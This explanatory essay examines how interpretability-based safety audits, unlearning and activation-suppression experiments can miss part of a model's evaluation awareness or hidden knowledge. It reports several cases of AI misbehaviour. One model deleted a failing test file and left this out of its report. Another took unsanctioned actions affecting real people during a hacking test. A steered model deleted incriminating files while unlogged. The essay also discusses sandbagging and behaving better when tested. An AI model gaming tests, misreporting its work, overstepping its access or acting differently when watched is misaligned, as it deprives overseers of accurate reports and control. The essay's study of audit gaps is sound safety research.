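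Broader rewording can reveal a lot of supposedly forgotten information. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study of models that seemed to have forgotten information according to standard tests, but could still reveal it when researchers asked different questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered such facts in up to 84.3% of tests. The typical rate may be much lower.

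Multi-step questions test whether a model can still use a fact that it no longer outputs. Suppose an edit makes a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris. If the edit has fully replaced the old fact, the model should also output that visitors pay in euros. If it outputs dollars, the old fact may still be influencing its reasoning. Reversed questions are an even harder test for ROME. The subject of "Name a famous tower in Seattle" is "Seattle", so the key may be nearly at right angles to the edited key. The edit then has little effect, for the same reason that it has little effect on unrelated facts, and the model can still name the Space Needle.

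A wrong answer to a multi-step question is weak evidence that an edit removed knowledge, because models sometimes fail such questions even without the edit. Researchers can reduce this problem by using only questions that the unedited model answers correctly. A right answer doesn't prove that the knowledge remains, because the model may have memorised the final answer separately and not need the intermediate step.

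Relearning tests examine the weights more directly. Deeb and Roger gave an attacker some of the facts that a method was supposed to have removed. The attacker finetuned the model on them and tested it on other facts the method had targeted, which nobody could guess from the first set. According to 凤凰网, accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The finetuning never included those facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

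If an unlearned model relearns the facts with much less training than a model that never knew them would need, it probably retained something about them. Slow relearning is harder to interpret, since a different attack might recover the facts faster.

Some methods hold up better, such as the one in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (Sondej and Yang, 2025). It finds the directions that activations and gradients commonly share across texts, and removes them before calculating the unlearning update. This is almost the opposite of a top-k edit, which would rank the shared directions first because they vary most. Those directions carry general abilities instead of the facts to be forgotten. After an attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the drop in accuracy was 80 times as large as with the best alternative on hazardous biology questions, and 30 times as large on cybersecurity questions. These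 ratios can exaggerate the difference, because the alternative's drop may have been close to zero. For example, if its drop on the biology questions was 0.2 percentage points, CIR's was 16 points.

A more radical option is to decide where the knowledge goes before the model learns it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a separate group of neurons to every layer for each category of sensitive knowledge. Training on text from a category changes only the matching group, which developers can later switch off. Because training puts the knowledge in a small, known set of components, nobody has to infer its location from scores. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and hasn't used the method in any of its production models.

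## What happens to a safety audit if the edit misses part of the effect?

Developers audit a model before release to find out whether it might lie, sabotage work or help users commit crimes. Much of an audit consists of putting the model in invented scenarios and reading what it does. But a model may recognise that a scenario is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in real use. Some auditors therefore suppress the internal representations that seem to carry this awareness and run the scenarios again. If the model still behaves well, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the suppression worked, and editing a few vectors may leave much of the awareness in place.

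In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network and left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested. Test results alone can't settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour during tests.

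### Fourteen vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a suppression experiment in detail. The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent or support evaluation awareness:

- Four were SAE features that became more active on misalignment tests between an early training snapshot and the final model. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".
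- Six were SAE features that the researchers found by less systematic means, such as looking at what was active when the model wrote that it was being tested. One had the label "living in a simulation or dream".
- Four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario".

None of these methods ranks candidates by their effect on behaviour, so nothing guarantees that the 14 include the most influential ones.

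The researchers then steered the model away from each vector at every token. They chose the strength by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't garble the output. The table gives the results on three tests.

| Test | Responses that mention a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
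| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention being tested less often. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength, which reduced these mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. The misbehaviour therefore wasn't simply a reaction to any strong disturbance. The control is less convincing for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because those vectors varied in length and didn't match the random features.

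In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window when nobody was logging its actions. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the vector that distinguishes being tested from having a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of being tested can influence the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't express it. But the model also skipped its usual written reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have just made it reason less well.

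The researchers also ran longer audits, in which another model plays the user and invents the situation as it goes. Suppression again increased bad behaviour, mostly compliance with harmful instructions. The model didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It was also reassured that even the most effective suppression left the misbehaviour rate below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11% on the first test. That comparison would be stronger if the suppression were complete. The 8–9% is the largest effect of any single vector, and the card reports no run that suppressed all 14 together. If several vectors carry the same information, suppressing one at a time could miss most of their joint effect, as happened with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2.

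There is also direct evidence that the chosen features account for only part of the effect. In 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, which misbehaved more often, the first four features only weakly predicted which responses were misaligned, even among responses that never mentioned a test.

### How much awareness is left?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 estimates what the suppression left behind. The researchers subtracted four vectors, all derived from pairs of prompts, each at about a tenth of the length of a typical activation. At higher strengths, the outputs started to degrade. This limit on strength is a second reason suppression may be incomplete, because even a perfectly chosen vector may be impossible to remove fully without damaging the model.

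Suppressing one vector, again the contrast between testing and conversation, moderately increased misbehaviour in the longer audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Suppressing the other three vectors or the random controls had much smaller effects. Misbehaviour stayed near zero on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, whichever vector the researchers suppressed.

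For the blackmail test, the researchers also looked for awareness that the model didn't express. They passed the activations at 50 random tokens from each response to an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned being evaluated. Suppression nearly eliminated explicit mentions of a test. It also substantially reduced unexpressed awareness, but its rate remained fairly high.

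The leftover awareness makes the near-zero blackmail result much less informative. The model may have behaved well because it is well aligned, or because it still represented the situation as a test. Anthropic measured this awareness only on the blackmail test, so nobody knows whether the other reassuring results have the same weakness.

The leftover effect may be smaller than it looks, though, because counting a response as aware if any of its 50 tokens is positive inflates the rate. Suppose the oracle wrongly reports awareness at 2% of tokens, and its mistakes are independent. Then about 64% of responses with no awareness would count as aware (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Running the same procedure on ordinary conversations would give an estimate of the false alarm rate.

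Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included a control of this kind, using a similar tool that describes activations in words. The tool found unexpressed awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work, or 0.3%. In the longer audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, most of it unexpressed, and another 9.4% were ambiguous.

The suppression experiment in that card used three new vectors on an early version of the model. All three moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. But Anthropic doesn't report using the tool on the steered model, so the card gives no estimate of how much awareness survived.

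The problem is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a review of the latest models in which a judge decides whether internal evidence links awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The judge found such a link in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection seems logically right to me, because the figure could be 43% whether awareness made the model slightly more cautious or led it to take a completely different action.

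### From 60% to 100%

An audit can underestimate misbehaviour if its edit misses part of the effect. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 2% of test scenarios, and the rate rises to 5% when auditors suppress a set of awareness features. Suppose these features carry 60% of awareness's influence on behaviour. If misbehaviour rises in proportion to the influence removed, removing all of it would add 3/0.6 = 5 percentage points, for a total of 7%.

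But the effect may not be proportional to how much of the awareness is suppressed. Suppose each scenario has a level of temptation, and the model misbehaves whenever the temptation exceeds the restraint that comes from awareness. The restraint starts at 10, and the suppression lowers it to 4. Given the measured rates, the temptation is above 10 in 2% of scenarios and between 4 and 10 in another 3%. Full suppression would add every scenario with a temptation between 0 and 4, but the experiment doesn't show how many there are.

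| Scenarios with temptation between 0 and 4 | Misbehaviour under full suppression |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 7% |
| 30% | 35% |

Auditors could also suppress 20% and 40% of the influence to see whether the rate is accelerating or levelling off. The results would make some of these outcomes more plausible than others, but they couldn't rule out a jump beyond 60%.

In a real audit, nobody knows the 60% figure either, and the drop in explicit mentions of a test is a poor substitute for it. For Opus 4.6 on the blackmail test, that drop would suggest almost complete suppression, although the oracle still found awareness in many responses. Sample size is also a problem, because auditors would need nearly 600 independent runs each with and without the suppression to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%. The Sonnet 4.5 tests in the table with stated sizes had 100 and 50 prompts.

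### When the edit changes something else

A suppression experiment can also overstate the role of awareness if the edit directly weakens the model's safety behaviour. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues tested this on the reasoning model QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3 in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026).

They collected responses in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test. For each neuron, they compared its average activation in the sentences that mentioned the test with its average elsewhere in the same responses, and divided the difference by the neuron's standard deviation. They ranked all neurons by the size of this score and fixed the top ones at their average activation in the other sentences. Before the edit, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark.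 Fixing the top 5,000 neurons reduced this to at most 1.4%, while fixing random neurons had little effect.

In QwQ-32B, editing 1,000 neurons considerably reduced mentions of a test, and the model refused harmful requests about as often as before. With more neurons edited, mentions stayed near zero but refusals kept falling. An auditor could read the drop in refusals as a sign that the larger edit was reaching remaining awareness of the test that the model did not express, or equally as a sign that the edit was damaging refusal.

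To separate these explanations, Feng and colleagues repeated the edit while protecting refusal. If Δ is the change that the edit makes to an MLP block's output, and r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, they replaced Δ with

Δ − (r·Δ) r

This leaves the block's output along the refusal direction as it was and keeps the rest of the edit. Mentions of a test stayed equally rare, but the model regained about half of its lost refusals. On one benchmark, they attribute the drop in refusals as follows:

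| Source of the drop | Share |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning no longer mentions a test | 4–10% |
| The neurons write less along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Less unexpressed awareness, or other internal changes | 39–47% |

If the same were true of the invented audit, half of the three-point rise would be a side effect, and awareness would account for only 1.5 points. Scaling that up from 60% gives 2 + 1.5/0.6 = 4.5%. The two errors would roughly cancel, but an auditor who had measured neither couldn't know that.

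However, the refusal component may not be a side effect. If awareness activates these neurons and they push the model towards refusing, that push may be how awareness makes the model behave better in tests. Protecting the component would then hide the effect the auditor is looking for. Or the neurons may have two unrelated functions. The auditor could test this by checking whether they push towards refusal just as strongly on realistic requests where the model shows no sign of awareness.

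The evidence about unexpressed awareness is also fairly weak. Feng and colleagues measured it with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. On prompts where the model had not yet written anything, fixing 30,000 of the chosen neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but fixing 30,000 random neurons also lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop may therefore not depend on which neurons were chosen.

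### Four kinds of audit claim

How a missed tail affects an audit depends on what the auditor claims. If the auditor claims that suppressing a representation changed little, a missed tail makes the model look safer than it is. The blackmail result for Opus 4.6 is one example. Another is Anthropic's test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which suppressed awareness and refusal vectors while the model answered biology questions. The model's scores didn't change significantly, which we would expect if it wasn't sandbagging, but also if the edit was too weak to stop it from sandbagging.

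The best check for such a claim is to try the same edit on a model known to behave differently when it detects a test. Feng and colleagues cite work by Hua and others, who built such a model and found that steering could make it act as if it were deployed, even when the prompt still contained a sign of testing. If an edit can't expose a difference that researchers planted, finding no difference in another model is weak evidence that none exists. Auditors should also measure the remaining awareness with a tool that wasn't used to choose the vectors.

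An audit might instead claim that certain features explain a behaviour. If the edit misses the tail of the effect, that explanation looks more complete than it is. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a model withholding correct answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement of harmful intent. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering 87% of the loss.

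This impressive result shows that a single feature can control the behaviour, but not that the feature normally causes 87% of it. Steering can push a feature well below its usual level, which can compensate for causes the edit leaves alone. A better check is to patch in the feature's value from the harmless version of each question, then run the complement test by patching everything else instead.

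If an edit meant to remove a dangerous capability misses the smaller components of the effect, some of the capability remains in the model. Unlearned models have recovered suppressed answers after researchers restored a few dozen neurons. To support a claim of removal, a developer therefore needs a low test score and tests of whether the capability returns when the questions are reworded or the model is retrained.

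The last kind of claim is that monitored features showed nothing alarming. This involves no edit, but the monitor still covers only a selected set of components and can miss anything outside it. Anthropic found an example in Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its final report. The tool that describes activations in words detected reasoning about how a grader would react at about 10% of tokens. The SAE features showed signs of rule-breaking but nothing about a grader, possibly because the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature.

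A monitor needs testing on cases where the problem is known to be present. Even if it catches all 30 planted cases, its true miss rate on similar cases could be nearly 10%. Its miss rate on problems nobody thought to plant could be higher.

### One line of evidence among several

Developers don't rely on these experiments alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment across many contexts. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. In the system cards, suppression experiments are one part of the alignment assessment, alongside many behavioural tests. Another Anthropic risk assessment lists exploratory interpretability work with tests of sabotage ability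 and of whether the model's written reasoning is faithful.

So if a suppression experiment missed half of the effect, the argument wouldn't fail completely, but the pieces of evidence for it are not fully independent. Confidence in earlier models also came partly from audits, and if each of those audits missed the effect of the smaller components too, the good track record is weaker evidence than it appears. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

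Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If METR is right, incomplete audits haven't mattered much so far, but they will matter more as models become more capable.

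Selective methods provide stronger evidence when they find a problem than when they find nothing. An edit that reaches only part of a representation can still show that the representation matters, as the Sonnet 4.5 experiment did when misbehaviour rose from zero. In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAE features. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so we can't tell how much the features contributed, but none of them needed a complete account of the model to find the problem.

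Developers increasingly use interpretability for this kind of investigation. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to decompose models completely to monitoring them for unexpressed misalignment and finding the causes of specific incidents. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes internal monitoring more necessary, but it also removes one of the main ways to notice what an internal monitor has missed.
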